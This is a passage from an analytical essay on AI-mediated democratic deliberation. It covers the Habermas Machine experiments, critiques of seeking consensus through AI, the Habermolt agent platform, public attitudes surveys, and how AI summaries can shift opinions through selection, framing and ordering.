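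In 30% of rounds, participants said their view had moved closer to the group's, while in 60% they reported no change. Yet in two thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of what they now thought. People can evidently feel that a statement represents their view without having changed their position. A mediator should hope for that, but it also means that high endorsement is weak evidence that anyone learned anything.

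### The weight of minority views

Any system designed to win endorsement might do so by favoring the majority. To check for this, the researchers used another language model to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of numbers, and measured where each fell on a line from "no, I disagree" to "yes, I agree". They could then estimate how much the minority's opinions had contributed to the group statement's position.

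Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 after the critiques, about a quarter more. The weight probably rose because the first draft leaned toward the majority, the minority objected, and the machine then revised the draft toward the minority's views.

People still moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. So a statement can give dissenters a larger share of the text than their share of the group, even as opinion in the group moves toward the majority.

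The position measure is fairly crude. Its correlation with the participants' own ratings was 0.64, so it accounts for about 41% of the variation in them. It also records only which side a text supports and how firmly, so a statement on abortion could score exactly in the middle of the scale and still leave out the reason that mattered most to the minority.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, to bring together 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in spring 2023 and used the machine on nine questions. Agreement within groups rose as before. Every group discussed the same questions, so the researchers could also check whether separate groups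 moved in the same direction, and they found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three is weaker. Opinion on Brexit did not move at all.

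On asylum and national pride, a minority position became a majority one. In an official assembly, such a shift could change the recommendation, so it matters whether a slant in the machine's statements caused it. Tessler and colleagues tested this by counting how many of the machine's statements fell on the "yes" side of each group's median opinion. Groups with more of these statements did not move significantly further toward "yes".

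They conclude that bias in the model does not explain the shifts, a stronger claim than the test can support. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, so the plausible range runs from slightly below zero to about 0.25. The test also can't detect a slant in the choice of reasons. Four of the five shifts, all but the one on national pride, were toward positions considered left-wing in British politics. This may have happened because people heard each other's reasons, or the model may have contributed. The assembly's results can't settle this because it had no comparison groups that discussed the nine questions without the machine.

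### No evidence phase

The virtual assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony of a normal citizens' assembly. Members of the Irish assembly spent five weekends on one constitutional amendment, while participants in the virtual assembly covered three questions in an hour, relying on what they already knew. The machine can't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they write, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They say any real use should be part of a larger process with carefully chosen participants.

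In Leike's terms, the machine takes people's value input as they write it and does one part of the cognitive labour, working out a compromise, but it doesn't help with the other part, understanding the evidence. In their later essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest filling this gap with an assistant that draws on vetted material, answers each person's questions and helps them put their view into words before the group meets. They warn that this one-to-one coaching builds rapport and so adds a risk of manipulation. The mediator is safe partly because it gives people no information about the facts, but it would then depend on an assistant with much more opportunity to steer them.

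### Trust in a machine that seems neutral

People may like a statement partly because a machine wrote it, as Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the philosophy of AI research group MINT Lab, they argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as the ranking method and the tuning of the models. In the invented example, Ben might accept statement A as the objective result without knowing that another reasonable rule would have chosen C.

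Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, raises a similar worry in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post for Communications of the ACM. He thinks people who believe a statement is neutral may examine it less critically. He also asks whether they would judge the same words differently if a human mediator had written them.

Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the group statements, so the belief that it was objective could explain some of the machine's lead over human mediators. That belief doesn't explain well why participants preferred the revised statements to the initial ones, because the machine wrote both. It also doesn't explain why groups converged in the rounds that human mediators won.

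It is also unclear whether people see AI as more neutral. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment on one-to-one conversations in which some participants saw an AI label and others a human one. Those who saw the AI label rated the intervention as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. Within that group, however, the people most inclined to think of machines as objective rated it as more neutral and changed their beliefs more. So an AI label might reduce trust on average and still lead the people Cohen and Kugelberg are concerned about to trust too much. Conversations about health conspiracies differ greatly from group mediation, and the direct test would be to give groups identical statements with different labels.

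The later essay deals mainly with the opposite problem, that people may reject an algorithm's output even when it is better. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, call the general reluctance to deliberate with AI an "AI penalty". One remedy in the essay would help with both problems. The system could show participants how it predicts they will rank the drafts and let them correct the predictions. Cara would then see that the system had her ranking wrong, and everyone would see that the result depends on fallible predictions.

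### Agreement as the goal

Nicolás Palomo Hernández, a political theorist, makes the most detailed case against the design. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025), he argues that the machine makes agreement necessary, because the process can't end with participants finding their positions irreconcilable. He points out that Habermas calls consensus unattainable. On this reading of Habermas, people who deliberate must be open to agreeing, since otherwise they are only trying to impose a position, but they don't have to reach agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar objection to Volpe, and adds that people need to be able to trace and contest how a system represents them, even if they endorse the result.

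Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view. In the 2024 article they say that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. The essay goes further and defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the next meeting its agenda. They also say that the system should produce proposals for people to discuss and not binding policies. (Whether AI should have any part in binding decisions is a separate dispute.)

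This answers the claim that the machine must hide disagreement, but not the worry about its reward model, which scores drafts by predicted agreement. An honest account of a deadlock will win if the participants prefer it to a vague compromise, and the experiments don't show how often they would. The essay concedes that in much larger groups, seeking endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

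An alternative is to drop the single statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) compares the Habermas Machine with Generative Social Choice, a method in which a language model helps produce several statements that together represent the range of views in a group. On abortion, the result might be three positions with a note of who holds each, much like a citizens' assembly report with minority reports attached. That seems better suited to a question on which people are divided. A single statement is more useful when the group has to sign something, such as a contract or a negotiated text.

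### Minds that change without argument

Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine can only add up preferences formed outside the process. This is wrong about the outcome, because many participants changed position, but he has a point about the design. The machine does not test whether people changed their minds for good reasons, and nobody has to defend a view against someone who rejects it. He also describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, but he bases this on a 2022 predecessor that maximised average expected agreement, whereas the later system counts rankings.

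Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, call the result "deliberation without citizens". Sætra also objects to calling it deliberation when people sit apart and deal only with a machine. He thinks much of the value comes from the disagreement and emotional reactions that the machine removes, because they help people understand each other's values. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. McKinney and Chwalisz require participants in a mini-public to listen and respond to each other, so the virtual assembly was not a mini-public by their standard.

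Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that caucus mediation loses body language and the chance to form relationships. In return, people can state an unpopular view without facing the others, and fluent speakers can't dominate. They report that participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. They regard it as an open empirical question whether trust between participants is necessary for a good proposal or for its lasting acceptance. They add that decisions also affect people outside the room, so involving many more people may be worth some loss of contact.

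The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because a group could use the machine and also talk. The essay proposes that a human facilitator could use the machine to produce drafts and edit them before showing them to the group. Members could then argue over the draft in person. This would restore most of what Sætra thinks is lost, but it would also bring back the cost and the limit on how many people can take part.

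### Control of the options and unequal stakes

The machine's designers also chose what people could discuss. They had a language model generate 10,000 questions from 175 examples they had written, then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández objects that this puts the political agenda in the hands of an AI system and a few engineers. He acknowledges that the machine could just as well use questions that citizens choose.

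Control over the drafts is harder to remove. A vote is only as fair as its options, and Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that writing the candidate statements gives a language model a new kind of agenda control. The essay acknowledges this problem too. The 2024 system avoided exact duplicates but had no other way to ensure that the candidates covered the group's range of views.

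Blair and Larson's solution is to build fairness into the writing, one word or part of a word at a time. They represent each participant by a language model that has read that person's opinion. At each step, the system considers possible next words and asks how likely each participant's model would be to write them. It keeps several promising drafts going and favours those that do best for the least satisfied participant. If $\bar L_i(X)$ is the average log-probability that participant $i$'s model gives to the words of statement $X$, the measure of success is

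$$\max_i\, e^{-\bar L_i(X)},$$

where a lower number is better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, their best search method averaged 2.87. A version of the Habermas Machine that used the same base model with prompts scored 9.67, and the original scored 15.69.

These gaps look large, but Blair and Larson judged the search by the same measure it was optimising. The original machine's statements also came from a different model, which by itself could make their wording look improbable. Using 42 people's opinions on abortion, they found a fairly low correlation between such probabilities and real ratings. They have shown that a system can protect the worst-off participant by a stated rule, but finding out whether that participant would notice requires asking people.

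In their letter *A Fair Habermas Machine Should Account for Unequal Stakes*, Spang and Coeckelbergh object that the machine's rule, though clear, ignores how much an issue matters to each person. On a question about evictions, for example, the machine would give a tenant's ranking the same weight as a homeowner's. The essay contains a partial defence of equal weights. Comparing the strength of different people's preferences is philosophically doubtful, and a system that tried would reward those who exaggerate. Leike's quadratic voting limits exaggeration because extra votes use up a limited budget, but the machine has no such budget.

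People could also game the Habermas Machine by misstating their opinions, because it relies on people to write what they think. A campaign group could tell its supporters to submit extreme opinions in the hope of pulling the compromise their way. *AI and Democratic Publics*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, objects that deliberative approaches tend to assume away competition between organised factions. It says that researchers need to test for such manipulation, and that nobody knows whether people would take part in good faith with real political stakes. The 2024 experiments had no such stakes, and Oleart and Palomo Hernández report that the machine's designers do not intend to use it publicly.

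### A successor in which agents take part

Later work has tended to extend the idea rather than repeat the experiments. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and can join new discussions by itself. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may propose one. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine, but the agents' rankings decide the result without a human vote afterwards. Users can edit anything their agent has done, and the site then recalculates the result.

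At the time of writing, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes on a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's.

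They also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using two language models as judges, and found a trade-off between representing the agents and being specific enough to act on. The site's method did best on representation, but the judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how actionable they were. Statements produced by a single request to a model to "be specific" scored 3.9 and 2.9. This fits the worry about bland consensus, but the evidence is limited. The judges disagreed sharply on how well the specific statements represented the agents, with one preferring them to a plain summary 26% of the time and the other 87%.

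The Habermas Machine's best protection against a wrong prediction is that participants themselves rank and criticise the drafts. Habermolt makes this optional, and sends users a weekly email about the agent action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, 8 had revised one.

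## The case for keeping AI out of binding decisions

On Habermolt, agents rank the draft statements for their users, so a group's statement can stand without any person having voted on it. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, object to this kind of delegation even where the agents predict their users' judgements well. They argue that language models should stay out of formal decision-making but could help in the informal public sphere, the unstructured discussion where citizens look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account.

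Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects that used language models for democratic purposes, mostly from the year or so after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The models summarised what people said, aggregated opinions into statements, represented individuals by predicting their judgements, or facilitated discussion. Lazar and Manuali assessed each role against six values.

| Value | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
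| Equality | everyone has an equal right to contribute to the decision |
| Authorisation | citizens control those who act for them and can hold them to account |
| Participation | people can exercise civic virtue by taking part in politics |
| Conciliation | people with opposed interests can live with the result |
| Transformation | people can change their preferences by engaging with each other |
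| Collective intelligence | the decision draws on what many people know |

The first three are non-instrumental, meaning they matter even when they don't improve the decision. Suppose a system could predict exactly what the Irish assembly would recommend. Using the prediction would save five weekends and produce the same text, but the 99 members would have had no part in deciding. Lazar and Manuali think this is a loss, because nobody can develop civic virtue by handing politics to an agent.

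This premise is enough to reject simulated mini-publics and voting agents, at least as replacements for people. But Lazar and Manuali think accurate AI summaries of public submissions are consistent with the non-instrumental values and might even support participation by making it less of a burden. They therefore need another premise to keep AI out of formal decisions more generally.

### A reason to accept defeat

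When citizens disagree deeply and have unequal power, every decision leaves some of them with a result they oppose, and a stable democracy has to give them a reason to accept it. A majority vote does this well because anyone can understand the rule, watch the count and see that their side had fewer votes.

Lazar and Manuali argue that if a language model produces the result, the losers have no such reason to accept it. They can't inspect how the model got from people's opinions to its answer, and running it again might give a different one. Nobody can guarantee that the model was unbiased or that an interested party didn't manipulate it with hidden instructions. Lazar and Manuali conclude that a procedure for settling conflicts must be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. They think language models can't meet this standard now and arguably never will.

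The case for excluding AI depends mostly on conciliation, because that concern applies to several roles at once. Even a summary will usually favour one side, and if its accuracy is easy to challenge, the other side has an excuse to dismiss it. In one test on comments sent to an American government agency, language models often introduced subtle but significant changes of meaning. But conciliation is one of the instrumental values, so this part of the argument depends on a claim about what makes people accept defeat, which experiments can test.

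The premise has less force when people vote at the end. In the Habermas Machine, anyone with the members' rankings of the drafts could recount them and get the same winner, but nobody can check why the model wrote those drafts and not others. That is a serious gap, though a human chair who drafts a compromise can't give a reproducible account of how they arrived at it either.

### An experiment in which everybody lost

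In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to losing a vote. They asked 181 online participants in the United States to vote on three proposals, such as raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour. The announced decision was always the opposite of the participant's vote.

Before learning the result, about half the participants saw a map of other people in the study. A language model had placed each person on it by predicting their support for the proposal from a 45-minute interview that an AI system had conducted. Participants could click on a person and hear recordings of them talking about their life and work. The other participants voted and saw only the decision.

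Among people who had not been interviewed, the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also raised willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though that estimate is less certain. Support for the policies did not measurably change. People seem able to accept a defeat more readily without changing their minds. This fits Lazar and Manuali's view that losers need to see where a decision came from.

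However, the map was misleading. The researchers had shown each participant a selection of interviewees who leaned the other way, so that everybody would lose. One participant suspected the percentages were not real, but decided the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. So a persuasive display can raise trust in a result that doesn't deserve it, and high acceptance is poor evidence that a procedure is legitimate.

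The benefit was also much smaller for participants who had given an interview, for whom the estimates imply a gain in trust of only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and reacted worse to losing. If so, the problem could be greater in a mini-public, where members give up whole weekends. The experiment didn't include a human-run process, so it can't show whether people accept defeat more easily from one.

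### Power and organised politics

*AI and Democratic Publics*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argues instead that losers accept defeat because they expect a reasonable chance of winning later. A party that loses an election still has its members and can fight the next one, but a mini-public usually breaks up after it reports, and its members don't lead a group that could bargain again.

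The essay's objection that research on deliberation ignores organised factions is based on the idea that people mostly form their political views in families, churches, unions and movements, and that they take part in politics as members of these groups, not as individuals who put their interests aside and reason together.

The essay's main example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Islamic centres, churches, childcare providers and rural organisers. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, progressive Christians in the coalition were furious, while its Muslim members and some others supported the ruling. The coalition held together without its members having to agree about abortion, and in 2023 it helped to pass a large package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. According to the essay, this was possible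 because the groups had learned to negotiate their interests over years of regular meetings, including four hours every other Monday for organisers.

Another example is the American debate over which patients should receive donated kidneys first. Doctors and scientists dominated it at first, then had to share it with patients and donor families. The Knight essay says the process took a decade and argues that repeatedly bringing these groups together made a compromise possible. Tessler and colleagues use the same case in their 2026 essay, but say it took 20 years and call the delay its only serious limitation. Patients lived under the old rules in the meantime, so the delay was a real drawback. AI could presumably have shortened the reading and drafting, but it's much less clear that it could have shortened the time people needed to learn to deal with each other. Neither essay separates these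 two parts of the process.

The Knight essay calls the Habermas Machine genuinely new, suggests that organised groups might use it to find common purpose, and accepts citizens' juries in a subsidiary role. It doesn't propose a ban, and its argument is stronger against treating mini-publics as a model for all of politics than against using AI in them.

### Losing the capacity to deliberate

The meetings that held ISAIAH together also gave its members practice, and DemocracyNext believes that mini-publics offer similar practice. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* describes seven "deliberative muscles", including reasoning about evidence, listening, and facilitating a group. People strengthen these abilities by using them and lose them through disuse, so a tool that does these things for them may leave them less able to deliberate, even if their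 recommendations improve.

A tool is "complementary" if people keep their ability once it is removed, as people trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. It is "competitive" if their ability declines. On this basis DemocracyNext regards transcription, translation and scheduling as taking almost nothing away from participants. An AI-written first summary that participants then question and revise deprives them of some practice, which may be worth it for speed or reach. Handing over facilitation, or making sense of a discussion, destroys the benefit of practice. One facilitator called sorting ideas into themes "the heart of the process", and others said the room lost energy when AI took it over.

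DemocracyNext's position conflicts with Leike's division of work more directly than Lazar and Manuali's argument does, because DemocracyNext sees some of the work Leike would give to AI as the exercise itself.

There is still little evidence that AI weakens these abilities. DemocracyNext cites a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues in which people performed worse after about ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading comprehension, once the help stopped. That is a short-term effect on individual tasks, and listening to an opponent is a different skill. DemocracyNext acknowledges that researchers haven't tested most deliberation tools this way, so it has to infer whether each one is likely to strengthen or weaken these abilities.

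DemocracyNext counts just over 1,000 deliberative assemblies worldwide. Even if each had 226 members, the average for a deliberative poll in the OECD data, only about 226,000 people would have practised deliberating. If AI let ten times as many take part, the total benefit might rise even if each person gained far less. DemocracyNext's best answer to this is that people with the right skills can keep a process running when a model becomes too expensive or a foreign supplier withdraws it. That is a good reason to keep training facilitators, but not necessarily to put one at every table.

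### Public willingness to take part

The "AI penalty" that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described comes from a preregistered survey experiment. In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, such as selecting participants or summarising contributions, drawn at random from a set of twelve. Three of the descriptions, chosen at random, said that AI tools did the work, and the other three said that humans did.

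| Response | Human does the task | AI does the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expects good deliberation | 56.9% | 47.5% |

People were especially wary of AI that handled information and arguments, which is where specialists expect it to help most. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same. Of the 761 respondents who had little or no interest in at least one AI-run format, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as the reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans. (The researchers had an OpenAI model sort these answers.)

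Interest fell by about 16% in relative terms. If real acceptances fell by as much, an organiser who normally posts 10,000 invitations would need about 11,900. The extra letters are affordable, but they wouldn't correct the imbalance in who accepts. The drop was larger among people who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw benefits in it, so the panel would lean towards people comfortable with AI. Organisers could correct for this by asking about attitudes to AI when they draw the final group, as they already do for age and income.

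No respondent used an AI system or received a real invitation, and familiarity might reduce the penalty. But people deciding whether to join a panel usually haven't tried its tools either. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that experiments such as those with the Habermas Machine study people who have already agreed to take part, so they can't detect those who would have stayed away.

Attitudes also depend on what the AI would do. The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like community decisions handled. Of these, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4% chose a human who decides for them. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

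While 38.0% of people said AI should be used to find common ground whenever that might be useful, only 13.5% would make the result the basis for new policy or rules. Some people, however, would let an AI take part on their behalf, with 26.6% willing to let one represent their arguments and 9.5% willing to send one to a meeting in their place.

Respondents also preferred AI help to human help on several kinds of decision, such as those about local services (46.7% to 35.8%). The German result seems to point the other way, but the Germans were judging who should run a process, while these respondents were asked about help with decisions. The samples differed too. The Collective Intelligence Project recruited online, 67% of its participants were under 35, and it says the survey is not a representative poll. The preference for having AI help people rather than replace them is large enough that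 it would probably hold in a more representative sample, but the preference for AI over human helpers might not.

### Exclusion without AI

Proponents of AI help reply that deliberation already shuts many people out. Tessler and colleagues argue that deliberation takes so much time that groups with more resources or more knowledge of the process can dominate. Sharoff makes a similar point about existing imbalances of power, and suggests that language models could help people express themselves in the style that institutions expect. DemocracyNext, though cautious, notes that people with more time and education are the most likely to read the long information packs.

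Translation shows most clearly why keeping AI out can be difficult. A 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, deliberated in seven languages, or 21 possible language pairs. An AI tool gave each member an end-of-day summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. Without AI, the assembly would have had to pay for human translation or choose members by the languages they spoke.

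In the abstract of her chapter *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore answers with "a qualified yes". In an interview with Democracy Technologies, she says human facilitators would cost too much for mass deliberation and, looking some 70 years ahead, imagines virtual ones. Lazar and Manuali doubt that a shortage of facilitators is the main obstacle. They think most voters don't want to spend the time. The German results suggest that AI facilitation could make people slightly less willing to deliberate, but 77.2% of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents said they would be more likely to take part if an AI sent them a report on how a decision would affect their household.

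Proponents can also point out that human advisers shape results. Lazar and Manuali concede that officials who summarise consultations are biased, but they still want a higher standard for AI, because people can be held accountable and because the biases of many human summarisers tend to cancel out, while one model's bias affects every case. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because a single team usually summarises each consultation, and the people whose views it overlooks aren't helped if another team errs the other way elsewhere. Accountability is the better reason, but an official could sign an AI summary and answer for its mistakes.

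The Habermas Machine and nearly all mini-publics only make proposals, so there is little left to dispute about binding decisions themselves. People can still disagree about whether AI should help produce advice that governments often follow. The distinction between formal and informal settings gives little guidance here, and Lazar and Manuali admit that it isn't sharp. They welcome models that translate, simplify and find information for citizens, but a citizen who reads a model's explanation at home on Friday may vote in an assembly on Saturday.

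A ban inside the assembly would also be hard to enforce. Members of the Irish assembly went home between meetings, and members of a similar assembly today could ask a chatbot about the evidence while at home. They would probably use different systems, and the organisers would have no record of the answers. An official assistant would at least leave a record that critics of the process could examine.

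AI is not obviously safer in the informal sphere either. Lazar and Manuali suggest using language models there to rank social media feeds and to argue people out of conspiracy beliefs. A slant in such a system could reach millions of people who have no balanced briefing or facilitator, including future members of mini-publics.

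## Can help with the facts leave people's values alone?

The usual defence of AI help for assembly members, whether from an official assistant or a chatbot at home, is that the AI deals with the facts and people do the judging. Leike's proposal rests on the same idea. An invented example shows how this division can fail even when the AI makes no mistakes.

A citizen on a panel about editing the genes of embryos has to decide whether the law should allow it. She cares about both benefits and harms, and gives benefits a weight of 0.6 and harms a weight of 0.4. There are five findings on each side, all true and all equally large. If she reads all ten, her score for allowing it is

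$$5 \times 0.6 - 5 \times 0.4 = +1.0,$$

so she votes yes. Suppose instead that she reads an AI summary with one of the benefits and three of the harms. Her score is then

$$1 \times 0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6,$$

and she votes no. Every sentence in the summary is true, and her weights never changed. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, and a survey of her values would find nothing unusual.

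The same summary would reverse the vote of anyone whose weight on benefits lies between 0.5 and 0.75. If the panel members' weights were spread evenly from 0 to 1, support would fall from half the panel to a quarter.

### Four routes from evidence to conclusion

Here the assistant changed the vote by selecting findings. It could also have done so by how it framed or ordered them, or by which options it listed.

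Any summary has to leave something out. If an assistant picked four of the ten findings at random, this citizen's vote would flip about a quarter of the time. If each member got a different random selection, many of these errors would cancel out in the vote, but errors from consistently favoring one kind of finding would not. The full list is also an imperfect standard, because somebody decided that there were five harms. A reviewer who split one of them into two would have lowered the citizen's score by 0.4.

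In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of one-sided summaries on 2,004 people. Participants saw mock search results on publicly debated health issues, with an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The attitudes of people who saw a summary were about a quarter of a standard deviation closer to the side it stressed than the attitudes of those who saw none. Two panels that read opposite summaries would therefore end up about half a standard deviation apart. Harm summaries lowered support for policies by nearly as much as they shifted attitudes, but benefit summaries had no clear effect on that support. The researchers made the summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment is little evidence of how one-sided ordinary summaries are.

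Framing means presenting the same finding in a different way. If 90% of edited embryos have no unintended changes, 10% do, and a writer has to choose which number to give. Suppose the wording makes each harm feel 60% larger to the citizen. Her score is now 3.0 − 3.2 = −0.2, even though she has all ten findings. It would be the same if her weight on harms had risen from 0.4 to 0.64. Nobody could tell from her vote which had happened, and she might not know herself. So the line between presenting facts and changing values is already unclear.

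A model can frame a topic without being asked to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read accurate summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

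| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with a conservative slant | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o with no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o with a liberal slant | 3.67 |

The uninstructed summaries moved readers about half as far from the Wikipedia average as the deliberately liberal ones did. The shift is small and was measured for only two events, and GPT-4o is now an old OpenAI model. The comparison also can't show which text was closer to neutral, since Wikipedia's editors choose their words too. But Leike wanted the briefs in his scheme to resemble Wikipedia articles, and here two accurate accounts of the same events left readers with different opinions.

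Summaries can also reduce slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) audits 41,331 summaries that three web browsers produced from articles by 15 news outlets across the political spectrum. The summaries were broadly accurate, with less political bias and less negative emotion than the articles. Reducing bias clearly improves a briefing, but reducing negative emotion may not, because the grief or anger in an account of a harm can help readers understand how much it mattered to the people who suffered it.

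Older models were less reliable, but they didn't always shift the tone in the same direction. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) found that four early or small models changed the overall tone of the text in about 22% of their summaries. With GPT-3.5, 8.6% of summaries of news interviews turned a neutral text negative, while 11.2% turned a negative one neutral. On product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that customers were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries were more positive. Buying a product is very different from judging a law, but the two results suggest that organisers can't assume they know how a model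 will shift the tone on a new subject.

The order of the findings can matter even if the assistant leaves nothing out. Suppose the citizen's attention fades, so that each finding counts 10% less than the one before. Her score is about +1.5 if she reads the five benefits first and about −0.2 if she reads the five harms first. Xu and colleagues found that summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes modestly more than summaries in the middle, but position made no clear difference to support for policies.

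Training in moral reasoning doesn't seem to protect people from such effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites a 2015 study in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order and framing influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the influence. Members of a mini-public are unlikely to do better.

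The options an assistant lists limit the result, whatever weights a person uses. Suppose a third option, allowing gene editing only in licensed clinics, keeps four of the benefits and only two of the harms. The citizen would score it at +1.6, higher than full permission. A neighbour with the opposite weights, 0.4 on benefits and 0.6 on harms, would score full permission at −1.0 and licensing at +0.4. Both would choose licensing over a ban, which scores zero. If the assistant lists only "allow" and "forbid", the citizen would vote to allow and the neighbour to forbid, and they may never learn that they could have agreed on licensing.

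*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) proposes a moral assistant that begins with this kind of narrowing. Given a dilemma, the system selects a set of relevant actions from everything a person could do, then works out their consequences and compares them with moral values. But which actions are relevant depends partly on what someone cares about. A person who thinks embryos have rights might want a limit on creating them, and a list about editing could easily omit that option.

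A final human vote gives limited protection against AI influence. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that human approval can become a rubber stamp when a machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. A record of the conversation may not show where an idea came from either. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that after a long exchange it is hard to separate what users would have said unprompted from suggestions they accepted.

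Because an assistant makes all these choices, checking its statements for errors is not enough to show that people's conclusions are their own. Human briefing teams make the same choices, so this is not an argument for briefing people without AI.

### When learning changes the weights

So far the citizen's weights have stayed at 0.6 and 0.4. If they stayed there in real life, a better assistant could in principle solve the problem by giving her a complete and balanced picture. She could then apply her own values to it.

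*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the simplest case of factual help that leaves a person's values alone. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Telling Fred this changes his choice of box but not his wish for the diamond. Much help with evidence works this way. A panel member who supports a policy because they want fewer deaths, and then learns that it would cause more, is in the same position as Fred.

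Other kinds of learning don't fit the pattern. Members of the Irish assembly heard people describe their own experience of the issue. A member might leave such a session giving more weight to the woman, or to the unborn, without having corrected any factual mistake. If the citizen on the gene-editing panel met families affected by the technology and her weight on benefits fell to 0.45, she would vote no with all ten findings in front of her, at a score of −0.5, because what she wants would have changed.

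Yudkowsky has a measure for how far such a change goes, which he calls distance. At a short distance, people would readily agree with their extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At a medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, they could not understand it at all. He thinks a human helper should rarely go beyond the short distance, because people are bad at predicting what others would come to want and too ready to interfere for others' own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle it. (Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to the superintelligent AI that is his real subject.)

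A citizens' assembly works mostly at what Yudkowsky calls medium distance, where people change their views through education and argument. Its members come for both, and organisers expect some of them to change their minds. An assistant that supplies the education is therefore doing something Yudkowsky thinks even a well-meaning friend should do carefully.

### Reflection that depends on its path

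One might hope that if a person reflected carefully for long enough, the order in which she saw the evidence would stop mattering and the assistant's influence would disappear.

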